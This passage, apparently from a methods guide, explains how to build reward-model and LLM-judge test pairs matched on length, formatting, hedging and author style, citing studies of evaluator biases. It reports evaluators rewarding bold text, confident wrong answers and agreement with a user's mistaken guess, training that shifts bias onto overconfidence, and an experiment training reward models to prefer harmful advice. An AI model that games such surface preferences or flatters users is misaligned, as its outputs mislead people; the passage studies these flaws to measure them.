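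The complete guide is longer because it has more steps. The builder should leave the total lengths unequal but keep the number of words per step about the same, so that padding doesn't add to the difference. Both guides should use the same layout, such as a numbered list under one heading. The lists will still have different numbers of items because the guides have different numbers of steps, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that counts of bullets or headings depend mechanically on length anyway. Because the chosen guide is the longer one in all these pairs, the set also needs opposed pairs, in which padding makes the incomplete guide longer.

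When a prompt asks for a table and the test is whether the response provides one, Markdown is part of the quality being tested. The chosen response should have a table, and the rejected one should give the same facts in prose, with no difference in bold text or headings. A small difference in length may remain because a table needs markup and prose needs connecting words. The set should also include prompts that ask for prose, where the response with the table is the rejected one, because otherwise an evaluator that always favours tables would pass. If the test is instead whether the prices in the table are correct, both responses should have the same table except for one cell.

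### A benchmark that left chosen responses longer

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, built a test set for long responses, most of them over a thousand tokens. In all five subsets, the chosen responses are longer on average:

| Subset | Source of labels | Chosen (mean tokens) | Rejected (mean tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | LLM judges | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
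| Answers from retrieved documents | LLM judges | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | LLM judges | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | LLM judges | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Mathematical reasoning | Check of the solution | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |

Huang and colleagues noticed the length gap and chose to keep it. They argue that it doesn't necessarily indicate a bias towards verbosity, because detail is crucial in long texts and longer responses often contain more useful information. This is plausible for many of the prompts. A request for a report resembles the request for a full guide, and equalising length would remove some of what makes one report better than another. The reasoning subset also fits the argument, since the gap almost disappears where the label depends only on a correct solution and extra detail doesn't help.

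LLM judges that score longer responses higher would produce the same pattern, though. In the other four subsets, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response was better than the other three. The large gaps appear in exactly the subsets that these judges labelled. Because the type of task changes along with the source of the labels, the averages can't show whether the tasks needed more detail or the judges were biased towards it. The gaps could also come from differences between the models that wrote the responses, since many chosen responses come from large proprietary models and most rejected ones from smaller models.

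The labels often differ from GPT-4o's first impressions. When GPT-4o had to pick the best of four responses directly, it agreed with the label on only 46.5% of the question-answering items and 56.9% of the writing items, compared with 25% for guessing. This is somewhat reassuring, but both labelling models could still share a preference for length. Counting how many of the prompt's criteria each response meets would help test for this. If longer responses won only when they met more criteria, that would strongly support the argument that they win because of useful detail. If they also tended to win when both responses met the same number, the labels would probably be biased towards length. Without such a check, a high score on these four subsets is weak evidence that an evaluator recognises useful detail.

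A second test in the same paper handles length differently. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each response and similar but true or harmless statements at the same places in the other. The two responses in each of the 7,200 pairs have nearly the same length and content, but length varies from pair to pair, so the researchers could study its effect. GPT-4o generally found errors less often as responses grew longer, whereas the reward model they tested was less sensitive to length but better at catching errors near the end. The design suits correctness and safety, where one statement can decide the label. It would not work for completeness, because swapping one statement for another leaves the coverage the same.

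### Features that change together

Holding length constant doesn't hold constant the features that usually accompany it, and telling a model to change only one feature doesn't guarantee that it will. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how strongly a feature affects reward scores, instructs a language model to make a response longer or shorter but "change *nothing* else". The model then rewrites the rewrite, and the method compares the two rewritten texts. The resulting estimates differ significantly from those based on a single rewrite, probably because rewriting changes more than the intended feature and comparing two rewrites cancels some of those side effects.

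Lamparth and colleagues studied how such connections affect training by training a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token in the response. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended questions from the TriviaQA dataset fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers use the term "reward bias substitution" for this effect, in which correcting one bias redirects the pressure of training onto a related feature.

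A simplified case in their proof shows why the outcome is hard to predict. The learned reward is the sum of three features, which one can read as length, confidence and true quality. Removing the length term changes the trained model's averages as follows:

change in confidence = −*c* / *β*

change in quality = −*q* / *β*

Here *c* and *q* are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the model's answers before training, and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If longer answers contain more hedging, *c* is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the model more confident. If longer answers are also better, *q* is positive, and removing the reward also lowers quality. The experiment is consistent with a negative *c* and a positive *q*, though real training is not this simple.

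The values of *c* and *q* depend on the model being trained, and a fixed test set doesn't contain them. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score from a fixed set can show whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it. Their examples of such sets include RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Even a perfectly matched test therefore can't establish that a corrected reward model is safe to train with. To check this, they recommend using the reward model for training or to select responses, and measuring the effect on several features at once.

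None of this shows that matching a test pair on length makes its responses more confident or less accurate, because the evaluator doesn't learn from the pairs and so there is no training pressure to redirect. The correlations still matter for test design because they affect which responses a length match selects. In a separate study of 14,375 responses by eight models, Lamparth and colleagues looked at Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that didn't. If a builder selects pairs of equal length from such a pool to test whether evaluators prefer honest criticism to flattery, the selection will tend to favour unusually long endorsements or unusually short criticisms. These may differ from typical ones in tone, hedging or detail, and any such difference could become a new confound.

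Builders should therefore list the features likely to accompany length, such as confidence, sycophancy and formatting, and measure them again after matching, including within pairs. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published length correction and found that it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models then favoured shorter ones. The within-prompt result is the one that matters for a test set, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

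### The objection that users like formatting

Holding formatting constant may seem to discard something people value. A numbered list can be easier to follow than a paragraph, and people might like a chatbot less if it is trained with a reward model that ignores layout. In comparisons by Hu and colleagues, people clearly preferred ordinary answers to concise ones. This supports the concern somewhat, but only by analogy, because the comparisons were about the amount of detail and don't show how much people value Markdown.

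The objection is a good reason to test for user preference, but a test of correctness should still control formatting. Its labels should come from the facts, and both responses in a pair should have the same layout. In a test of user preference, the labels should come from people's choices, and the layout should vary as it does in ordinary use. Some preference pairs should present identical content in two layouts so that builders can see how much layout alone matters to people.

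A developer who cares about both user preference and correctness can report a separate score for each. Combining the pairs into one score would make some errors impossible to interpret, because the two tests can require opposite labels. For example, many users might prefer the cheerful, well-formatted answer about autumn leaves, especially if they don't know that the hormone it mentions is invented. That answer would be the chosen response in a test of preference and the rejected one in a test of correctness.

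## Matching length within each pair

Two sets of responses can have the same average length and still differ in length in every pair. Among 100 pairs, for example, the chosen response might be 20 tokens longer than the rejected one in 80 pairs and 80 tokens shorter in the other 20 (tokens are the words or parts of words that language models read). The differences add up to 80 × 20 − 20 × 80 = 0, so the average lengths are equal, yet a rule that always picks the longer response scores 80%. RewardBench's AlpacaEval Length subset could have this problem because its builders matched only the averages.

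Counting how often the chosen response is longer would expose this imbalance, but that count can mislead too. Suppose the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in 50 pairs and 80 tokens shorter in the other 50. Always picking the longer response would score 50%. But an evaluator that favors slightly longer responses and penalizes much longer ones could get every pair right, by picking the longer response when the gap is under 50 tokens and the shorter one when it is over.

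To rule that out, each side has to be the longer one equally often at every gap size. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, balanced training data this way, making the distribution of length differences symmetric in bins of 10. On one dataset, length and reward still correlated strongly, so balanced training data doesn't guarantee an evaluator without length bias. Matching goes further than balancing by making every gap small.

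### The procedure

1. Choose a unit of length: tokens, words or characters.
2. Set a tolerance for the gap within a pair, as a share of the longer response: (longer − shorter) / longer. At 5%, a 200-token response can go with one of 190 to 210 tokens.
3. Produce several candidate responses for each prompt, and decide which are better before looking at their lengths.
4. Keep a better and a worse response whose gap is within the tolerance. If several combinations qualify, choose among them so that the chosen response is the longer one about half the time.
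5. Check the finished set for the size of the gaps and for how often each side is longer, overall and within bands of gap size.

The unit of length matters because models split text into tokens differently, so two responses can have the same number of tokens for one evaluator but not for another. Huang and colleagues name the tokenizer behind their length counts (o200k_base), which lets others reproduce them. Character counts don't depend on a tokenizer, but they include every symbol in a table's markup. Word counts mostly exclude markup, but a long formula may count as a single word. A sensible compromise is to match on one unit and then check the others.

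*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, matched sentences for one control on word count and then on character count, with at least 98% exact matches. It also measured length differences in tokens, using each model's own tokenizer. The matches could be this close because the control needed only an unrelated sentence, which the researchers could take from any other item in the dataset. Someone building a pair that needs a plausible wrong answer to a particular question has far fewer candidates.

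Tolerances are often fixed numbers, such as the five words that Zou and colleagues allowed. A fixed number is stricter for long responses than for short ones, since three tokens are 15% of a 20-token answer but only 0.3% of a 1,000-token one. A percentage avoids this problem, but builders need to state what it is a percentage of. In one dataset described below, a 31-token gap is 23% of the longer average and 29% of the shorter. *SERL* (2025), a method in which a model learns from comparing its own responses, makes the tolerance adjustable, with smaller values limiting comparisons to responses closer in length.

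Step 5 needs both measurements because either can look harmless alone. If the chosen response is one token longer in every pair, the gaps are tiny, but the longer response is the chosen one 100% of the time. An evaluator is unlikely to detect a difference of one token in 300, but it might detect a difference of 20.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, checked both. They trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in one field and tested whether the preference spread to others. Harmful responses therefore carried the label "chosen", and the researchers didn't want the models to learn a preference for length instead. They assigned lengths to batches of responses without regard to the label. They also generated the harmful and sound responses in separate passes, because a model that writes both at once may turn them into a contrasting pair, with stylistic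 cues that give away which is which. Besides the share of pairs in which the chosen response was larger, they reported these averages:

| Dataset | Chosen (mean tokens) | Rejected (mean tokens) | Gap in tokens | Gap in hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training pairs | 221.4 | 235.1 | −5.8% | −1.6% |
| Financial training pairs | 201.8 | 222.7 | −9.4% | −2.7% |
| Politeness training pairs | 138.5 | 107.2 | +22.6% | +26.8% |
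| Evaluation pairs | 174.3 | 178.9 | −2.6% | +22.6% |

In the politeness pairs, which served as a comparison, both responses gave sound advice and the chosen one was politer. Their lengths did not match, plausibly because polite phrases add words. The evaluation pairs are the closest in length, but their harmful responses contain noticeably more hedging, so matching length well did not prevent a difference in tone.

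The share of longer winners should also be compared with the share expected by chance. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, analysed 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The response a reward model preferred was on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and it was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor. That may be right, but a random choice would pick the longest response 20% of the time, so the longest response won about one and a half times as often as expected by chance.

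### Four ways to get matched pairs

| Method | Length match | What else it changes | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample many responses and keep the closest right and wrong ones | Good if there are enough samples | Selects responses of unusual length for their kind | Kept responses differ from the discarded ones for the same prompt |
| Change a few words so that a response becomes wrong | Nearly exact | Can introduce contradictions or a change of tone | The altered part clashes with the rest, or harmless edits move the score as much |
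| Rewrite to a target length | Approximate | Facts and style | Facts go missing or appear, and rewritten text resembles other rewritten text |
| Truncate or pad | Exact | Completeness or concision | The ending breaks off, or sentences add nothing |

To match lengths by sampling, the builder asks one model for, say, 16 answers to a prompt and sorts them into right and wrong. Using a single model also keeps the author constant. Eight right and eight wrong answers give 64 possible pairs to search for a match in length, while fifteen right answers and one wrong one give only 15. The main advantage of sampling is that the errors are ones a model really makes.

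The weakness of selecting for equal length, as the Reddit example illustrated, is that it favours unusual answers. If right answers to a prompt average 200 tokens and wrong ones 300, the closest matches will tend to be around 250 tokens, which is longer than the average right answer and shorter than the average wrong one. A builder can check for side effects by comparing the kept answers with the rest of the sample on features such as hedging and number of steps.

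A builder can match length by changing only a few words. The simplest case is swapping one date for another, as in the Suez Canal example. Longer answers need more care. If a solution uses 12 in one line and the builder changes it to 15 without changing the lines that follow, an evaluator can spot the contradiction without knowing which number is correct. The builder should carry the error through the rest of the solution, unless the test is about noticing contradictions.

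A small edit can also change tone. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) shows a pair in which the chosen response has "respect" and "kind" where the rejected one has "ignore" and "cruel". The reward model lowered its score slightly at "ignore" and more sharply at "cruel". Length can't explain these drops, but an evaluator that just scores pleasant words higher would also rank the pair correctly.

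Some evaluators react to small changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a leading reward model reversed its preference after a few words changed. If a response scores lower after an error is added, the drop may therefore have little to do with the error. One control is to make a harmless edit of the same size at the same place, much as Huang and colleagues did with their inserted statements. If the harmless edit lowers the score as much as the error does, the pair doesn't measure whether the evaluator recognises the error.

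A language model can shorten the longer response or lengthen the shorter one to match, but the result often misses the target length. The abstract of *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned language models "consistently struggle to adhere to explicit length instructions". Builders therefore have to measure each rewrite and redo any that miss.

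A rewrite that hits the target length can still have lost facts in shortening or gained them in lengthening, so someone has to check it against the original. The rewriting model also adds its own style. If only the rejected response is rewritten, that style becomes a confound, so both responses should go through the same process even when one already has the right length. Assigning a length before the response is written, as Puri and Prakash did, avoids rewriting, but responses don't always come out at the assigned length, as their politeness pairs show.

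Cutting a response at a fixed token is easy and gives an exact length, but the answer is often at the end. A correct solution that loses its last line may no longer answer the question, which would make its label wrong. Cutting both responses at the same token is safer if the error that makes one response worse comes before the cut and both responses are still usable answers.

Padding the shorter response can make an evaluator judge it better or worse. GPT-4 judged an answer less favorably when Hu and colleagues repeated it three times. In *What to Edit Next* (2026), which is about suggesting edits to images, a reward model scored the padded version higher in all ten pairs whose two suggestions had the same meaning. Ten pairs of very short texts are little evidence about ordinary chatbot answers, but they show that a builder can't assume which way padding will shift the judgment. Padding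 also replaces the difference in length with a difference in verbosity. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, lists verbosity bias, a preference for unnecessary detail or repetition, separately from length bias.

For a test of correctness, small edits are usually the best starting point because they control the most variables. Edits alone would cover a narrow range of errors, so sampled pairs are worth adding. If an evaluator does much worse on the sampled pairs, the edits may have been too easy to spot, or the natural errors may be harder to detect. Padding is more useful for measuring an evaluator's bias than for making test pairs.

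### Counterfactual pairs from research on training

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, treat a response as determined by its content and its length. Content and length change together in ordinary data, so the researchers generate "counterfactual" responses that change one and keep the other roughly fixed. Their aim was to retrain reward models, but both kinds of pair, those matched on content and those matched on length, are also useful for testing evaluators.

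Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to B's length by removing filler and repetition or by paraphrasing, producing a variant A′ that keeps A's content. If the reward model now prefers B to A′, the researchers call this a preference flip and conclude that it originally preferred A because of its length. A second variant, A″, keeps A's length but changes its content, for example by removing details or substituting facts.

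For each original pair, the researchers made several versions with altered length and called the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. When a model based on OpenLLaMA-3B scored the pairs, 23,651 of 49,861 (47.4%) met this definition. The researchers started only from pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so this figure does not estimate how often length decides a reward model's choice in general.

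A and A″ can form an ordinary matched pair in a test if A″ is worse. A and A′ can't, because neither is supposed to be better, so neither choice can be marked correct. Their scores show how much a change in length alone changes the evaluator's score, which could help a builder set the tolerance. If a 10% change in length barely affects several evaluators' scores and a factual error affects them a lot, a 10% tolerance is probably strict enough. Comparing A′ with B is also useful if the builder knows independently which has the better content.

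The training labels are unsuitable for a test. After a flip, Kim, Oh and Lee label B as better than A′, but the flip shows only that length affected the model's choice. A may still have had the better content. They also label A as better than A″, although one of the edits that produces A″ is elaboration, which can improve a response. In one of their example edits, "Studying improves cognitive skills" becomes "Reading books enhances memory and focus". The second sentence makes a different claim but isn't clearly worse. Some wrong labels may be tolerable when training on many pairs, but in a test each one counts a correct judgement as an error.

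The training data includes only the shortened or lengthened versions that made one reward model flip its preference. A test set selected this way would consist of that model's known mistakes, so using it to compare that model with others would be unfair.

The researchers' definition of equal length is also too coarse for a test. They divided responses into five bins by token count and treated any two in the same bin as equally long. The top bin runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens, so responses of 400 and 4,000 tokens would count as a match, but responses of 200 and 210 tokens would not, because a bin boundary falls between them. This is less serious for training because few responses are close to the upper limit, but a test builder should measure the difference in length within each pair directly.

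It is harder to verify that the content stayed fixed. A classifier that checked the meaning passed about 473,000 of the 474,000 pairs meant to keep content fixed, and about 466,000 of the 471,000 meant to keep length fixed. These rates are less reassuring than they look because the classifier was trained on the same pairs, with the intended kind of edit as its label. It could therefore learn to recognise the kind of edit without checking whether the edit had worked. Some of the edits meant to change only length also turned prose into bullet points. Anyone who reuses the method needs people to check a sample, and should leave out edits that change the format.

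Kim, Oh and Lee tested their retrained models with a measure they call length-controlled accuracy. Its pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbot responses, and the preferred response is always shorter by at least two bins. All of the pairs are therefore opposed, and none is matched. The original reward model scored 24.9%, and the fully retrained version scored 49.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, and always picking the shorter response would score 100%. The gain is good evidence that the model lost its preference for long responses, but it doesn't show that the model began to judge content.

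### What strict matching costs

Wu and colleagues used a very strict length limit in an appendix to *reWordBench*. They had an LLM judge compare responses obtained with two reward models, one trained to give paraphrases similar scores and one with standard training, to test whether the first led to better responses. Because the judge might favour longer responses, they repeated the comparison on a smaller sample of pairs whose responses differed in length by at most three tokens, excluding identical responses.

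Between 100 and 250 cases remained, depending on the setting. The prompt sets for the main comparisons held about 3,000 prompts each, so if the researchers searched all of them, the limit of a few tokens kept between 3% and 8%. These cases were outputs of two systems, without labels for which was better, so the yield for labelled test pairs could be higher or lower.

The new reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of the length-matched comparisons in three settings. At 95% confidence, a win rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 250 cases and about 10 with 100. The first two results therefore favour the new model, but the evidence is clear only if their samples were close to 250 cases. The third result can't be distinguished from a tie. Wu and colleagues conclude that the advantage persists under stricter control of length, which is a reasonable description of the overall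 direction.

The same arithmetic applies to test sets. For an evaluator that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 1.4 points with 3,000 pairs, 5 points with 250 and 8 points with 100. The matched set may therefore be too small to rank two evaluators that are three points apart, even if they are easy to rank on the full set.

A smaller set is also a different set, because some prompts are easier to match than others. Short factual answers often come within three tokens of each other, and long explanations rarely do. Suppose half of the original prompts ask for facts and half for explanations, and that matching keeps 40% of the factual pairs and 4% of the explanatory ones:

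| | Factual prompts | Explanatory prompts | Evaluator's score on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original set | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Share after matching | 91% | 9% | 92.7% |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 95% | 70% | |

The evaluator's score rises by ten points because most of the difficult prompts are gone. Its accuracy on each kind of prompt is the same as before, but someone who compared the two totals might conclude that length had been misleading the evaluator.

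A percentage tolerance reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Sampling also favours prompts of medium difficulty, because a model that always succeeds or always fails on a prompt supplies no pair. Prompts on which better answers need more words will drop out under any tolerance, however many candidates the builder produces. If the test is meant to cover those prompts, matching is the wrong method for them.

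For the other prompts, builders can set a quota for each category before matching and generate extra candidates where the quota isn't met. Small edits help most with long explanations, since changing one statement in a 1,000-token answer hardly affects its length. Builders should publish how many prompts each category had before and after matching, and compare an evaluator's matched and unmatched scores only on prompts that appear in both sets.

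## Matching formatting, tone and refusal wording

Two responses of equal length can still differ in formatting and tone. One may have a heading, bold labels and a cheerful opening, while the other is a single hesitant paragraph. Simple rules are enough to count some of these differences, but tone, confidence and the writing habits of a particular model are harder to measure.

### Formatting that a rule can count

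For each response, a builder should record the number of headers, list items, bold passages, links, emojis and code blocks. Exclamation marks and stock openings such as "Sure" are also easy to count. Recording only whether a feature is present is not enough, because it would treat a response with one bold word the same as one with twenty. The count should skip text inside code blocks, where a hash sign may start a comment and an asterisk may mean multiplication.

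Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how evaluators react to six such features. For each feature, they built 200 pairs by removing it from chatbot responses that had it. The two versions in each pair were meant to be otherwise identical. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the version with the feature, with ties counted as half a win. An evaluator with no preference would score about 50%.

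| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

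With 200 pairs, a score between about 43% and 57% is compatible with no preference, and most of the scores fall outside that range. Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as biased on every feature except emojis and exclamation marks, but it preferred the version without the emoji 85% of the time. This strong bias against emojis can distort a test score as much as a bias in their favour. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

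The bold pairs isolate formatting best, since removing bold changes no words. Removing a link may also remove a source a reader would want, so some of the preference for links could be reasonable.

A preference for formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred response B to response A, but preferred A once it had bold text or lists. Because these are only two selected examples, they don't show how often this happens.

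People seem to care less about formatting than most LLM judges do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared Markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content, and four of its five LLM judges strongly preferred Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time and two human annotators averaged 57%. Thirty pairs are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the most extreme judges are far above it. GPT-4o's result also differs from GPT-4 Turbo's in the table above, so it isn't safe to assume that related models share a preference, although the two studies used different pairs.

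Pairs taken from existing preference data often have a formatting imbalance. In one large collection, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 42.8% of the responses GPT-4 preferred and 16.8% of those it rejected. In a collection labelled by Chatbot Arena users, the shares were 7.6% and 4.5%. Better models may also use more bold text, so these counts don't show that it caused the choices. The cause matters little to a test builder, because the formatting predicts the label either way.

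### Tone, confidence and the habits of a model

A simple rule can't measure vagueness or flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, measured length automatically but prompted a language model to label lists, jargon and vagueness. A builder who does the same should have people check a sample of the labels, because the model may confuse, say, a confident tone with a correct answer.

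Reward models can penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When only the correct answer had the phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge, even though the hedged version is more honest. A test of correctness should therefore use hedging in both responses or in neither.

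Agreement with the user can become a confound when the prompt contains the user's guess. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong guess from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. If a builder collects real questions in which the guess is usually wrong, the chosen response will usually disagree with the user, so the set also needs questions with correct guesses.

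The habits of the author model are the hardest feature to pin down, because they include word choice, sentence rhythm and much else. Fein and colleagues measured them through probability. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it tends to assign a higher one to text that resembles its own. For a model *m*, a prompt *x* and a response *y*, they calculated

*s*ₘ = log *P*ₘ(*y* given *x*) / (number of bytes in *y*)

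Δ*s*ₘ = *s*ₘ − (median of the same quantity over the other models)

Subtracting the median corrects for ordinary, predictable text, which is probable under every model. A high Δ*s*ₘ means a response is more probable under *m* than under the other models, so it has some of *m*'s particular style.

The researchers calculated this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses by 24 language models, and correlated the results with the scores of the five reward models. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12. Each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of some individual models. Squaring these figures shows that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

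Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the rewards, but their design supports a weaker claim because it doesn't hold quality constant. If responses that resemble Qwen's are better on average, a perfect evaluator's rewards would also correlate positively with that resemblance. Still, a test builder can't rule out contamination, and even an average effect this small could determine which response wins when the two scores are close. The safest course is to have the same author write both responses.

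### Drawing both responses from one model

The strongest simple control is to sample many answers to a question from one model, check each against a known solution, and pair a right answer with a wrong one. Both responses come from the same model under the same instructions, and the label doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the test set introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, does this on a large scale. Its correctness sets use questions from five benchmarks that a program can mark:

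1. Each of four models gets its own random draw of up to 500 questions per benchmark and answers each one 32 times.
2. The benchmark's own program marks the answers, for example by running code or by checking the final choice.
3. The builders discard a model's answers to a question if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of them are right, with exceptions for some benchmarks. This removes easy questions and many lucky guesses, in which nonsensical reasoning ends in the right option.
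4. For accuracy scores, they draw five pairs from each remaining set of 32 answers, each with one right and one wrong answer.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used the same idea for 350 harder pairs, all written by GPT-4o. They decided against mixing models because a weak model's errors may be too easy to spot, a judge may go by differences in style, and judges tend to favour their own writing. When one model writes both responses, a general preference for its style gives neither an advantage.

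One entry in PPE's results, NaiveVerbosityModel, is a useful check on whether the method works. Judging by its name, it simply scores longer responses higher. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same project, also reports the model's accuracy on hard prompts in PPE's other main set, where different models wrote the responses and the labels come from users' votes.

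| Source of the pairs | Accuracy of NaiveVerbosityModel |
|---|---|
| User votes, hard prompts | 59.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 50% |
| GPQA (science) | 48% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 52% |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 31% |

On the user votes, the length rule beat five of the dedicated reward models in the table. On four of the five correctness sets it did no better than guessing, though no one had matched the pairs on length. On the fifth, code, it scored 31%, so the wrong answer was usually the longer one. If ties are rare, a rule that picks the shorter program would score about 69%. Of the 15 real evaluators that PPE tested on the code set, only OffsetBias scored higher, at 74%. Its score may reflect skill at judging code, or partly a preference for short answers.

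### What still separates right answers from wrong ones

A model that is struggling with a problem may write more, repeat itself or hedge. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each, then sampled one right and one wrong solution per problem. The wrong solutions averaged 183.9 words, about 7% more than the right ones, which averaged 171.1. Same-model pairs therefore still need the length checks from the previous section, and the same checks on formatting and hedging.

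The marking program can also introduce formatting differences between the responses in a pair. Tan and colleagues found that it marked some correct answers wrong only because of their format. If one of these is paired with a correct answer in the accepted format, the label is wrong and formatting predicts it. They had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each solution and judge the final answer regardless of format, then dropped every response for which the model's and program's verdicts differed.

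Using one author also puts that author at a disadvantage as a judge, because the wrong answers are ones it found convincing enough to write. Tan and colleagues tested this by building a second set of 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the author:

| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

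A judge had to be consistent across both orders of a pair, so guessing would score below 50%. Claude leads GPT-4o by about 8 points on pairs written by GPT-4o but trails it by 9 on pairs written by Claude. The two sets contain different mixtures of questions, and Claude's pairs seem harder, since GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on them. Neither fact easily explains why the ranking reversed. A builder who wants to rank judges should use several author models, take both responses in each pair from the same model, and report each judge's results on its own pairs separately.

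Sampling both responses from the same model only works for questions with checkable answers. For advice, essays or conversation, builders usually have to start with responses that differ in style and make them more alike.

### Stripping and rewriting

A program can strip Markdown by deleting header signs, bold markers and list markers. It treats both responses the same way, costs almost nothing to run and can't accidentally correct an error in the text. But it leaves headings as stray phrases and bulleted lists as columns of fragments, and it may make tables unreadable. The response that had more formatting looks more broken afterwards, so an evaluator may still be able to identify it. Stripping works best when the original formatting was light, and counting the remaining line breaks shows which responses had heavier formatting.

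A language model can instead rewrite both responses as ordinary paragraphs, or put both into the same layout. This repairs the fragments but brings two risks. The first is that the rewriter corrects the mistake that made one response worse. *RATE* reports that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos when told to change something else, and a capable model may also correct a wrong date or an arithmetic error. Both responses would then be correct, but the label would still mark one as worse. Builders should grade both rewritten responses again and discard any pair whose label no longer holds. Telling the rewriter to preserve all claims, including false ones, may help but doesn't replace this check.

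The other risk, as when rewriting for length, is that the rewriter leaves its own mark. The experiment in *RATE* shows how large this effect can be. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, and then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected FsfairX's score. The true effect should be close to zero. Here is what happened to one review:

| Version | First letter | Typos | Score |
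|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to begin with a consonant | Consonant | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to begin with a vowel | Vowel | No | −5.6 |

The original scores 2.0 points lower than the first rewrite (−7.6 versus −5.6) because it contains typos, which the rewriter removed without being asked. Comparing only these two texts would wrongly attribute the difference to the vowel. The two rewrites score the same because both have the rewriter's clean spelling. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

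For a response *y* that has the feature, let *y*′ be a rewrite without it and *y*″ a rewrite of *y*′ with the feature restored. *RATE* estimates the effect as

effect = *R*(*y*″) − *R*(*y*′)

where *R* is the reward model's score. For a response that lacks the feature, *y*′ gains it and *y*″ loses it again, so the order of subtraction is reversed. The method then averages over many responses. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

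The paper proves that the averages are right under two conditions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effects of everything else. For example, if a rewriter fixes typos only when it makes a review more positive, the fixes don't cancel out. The conditions are sufficient, but the paper doesn't claim that every rewriter meets them.

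*RATE* measures an evaluator's sensitivity to a feature and doesn't produce labelled test pairs. But its principle of only comparing texts that have been through the same rewriter the same number of times also applies to building such pairs. Correctness still needs a separate check, because a rewriter that repairs errors will change the wrong response but not the right one. These changes depend on the label, so further rewriting can't cancel them.

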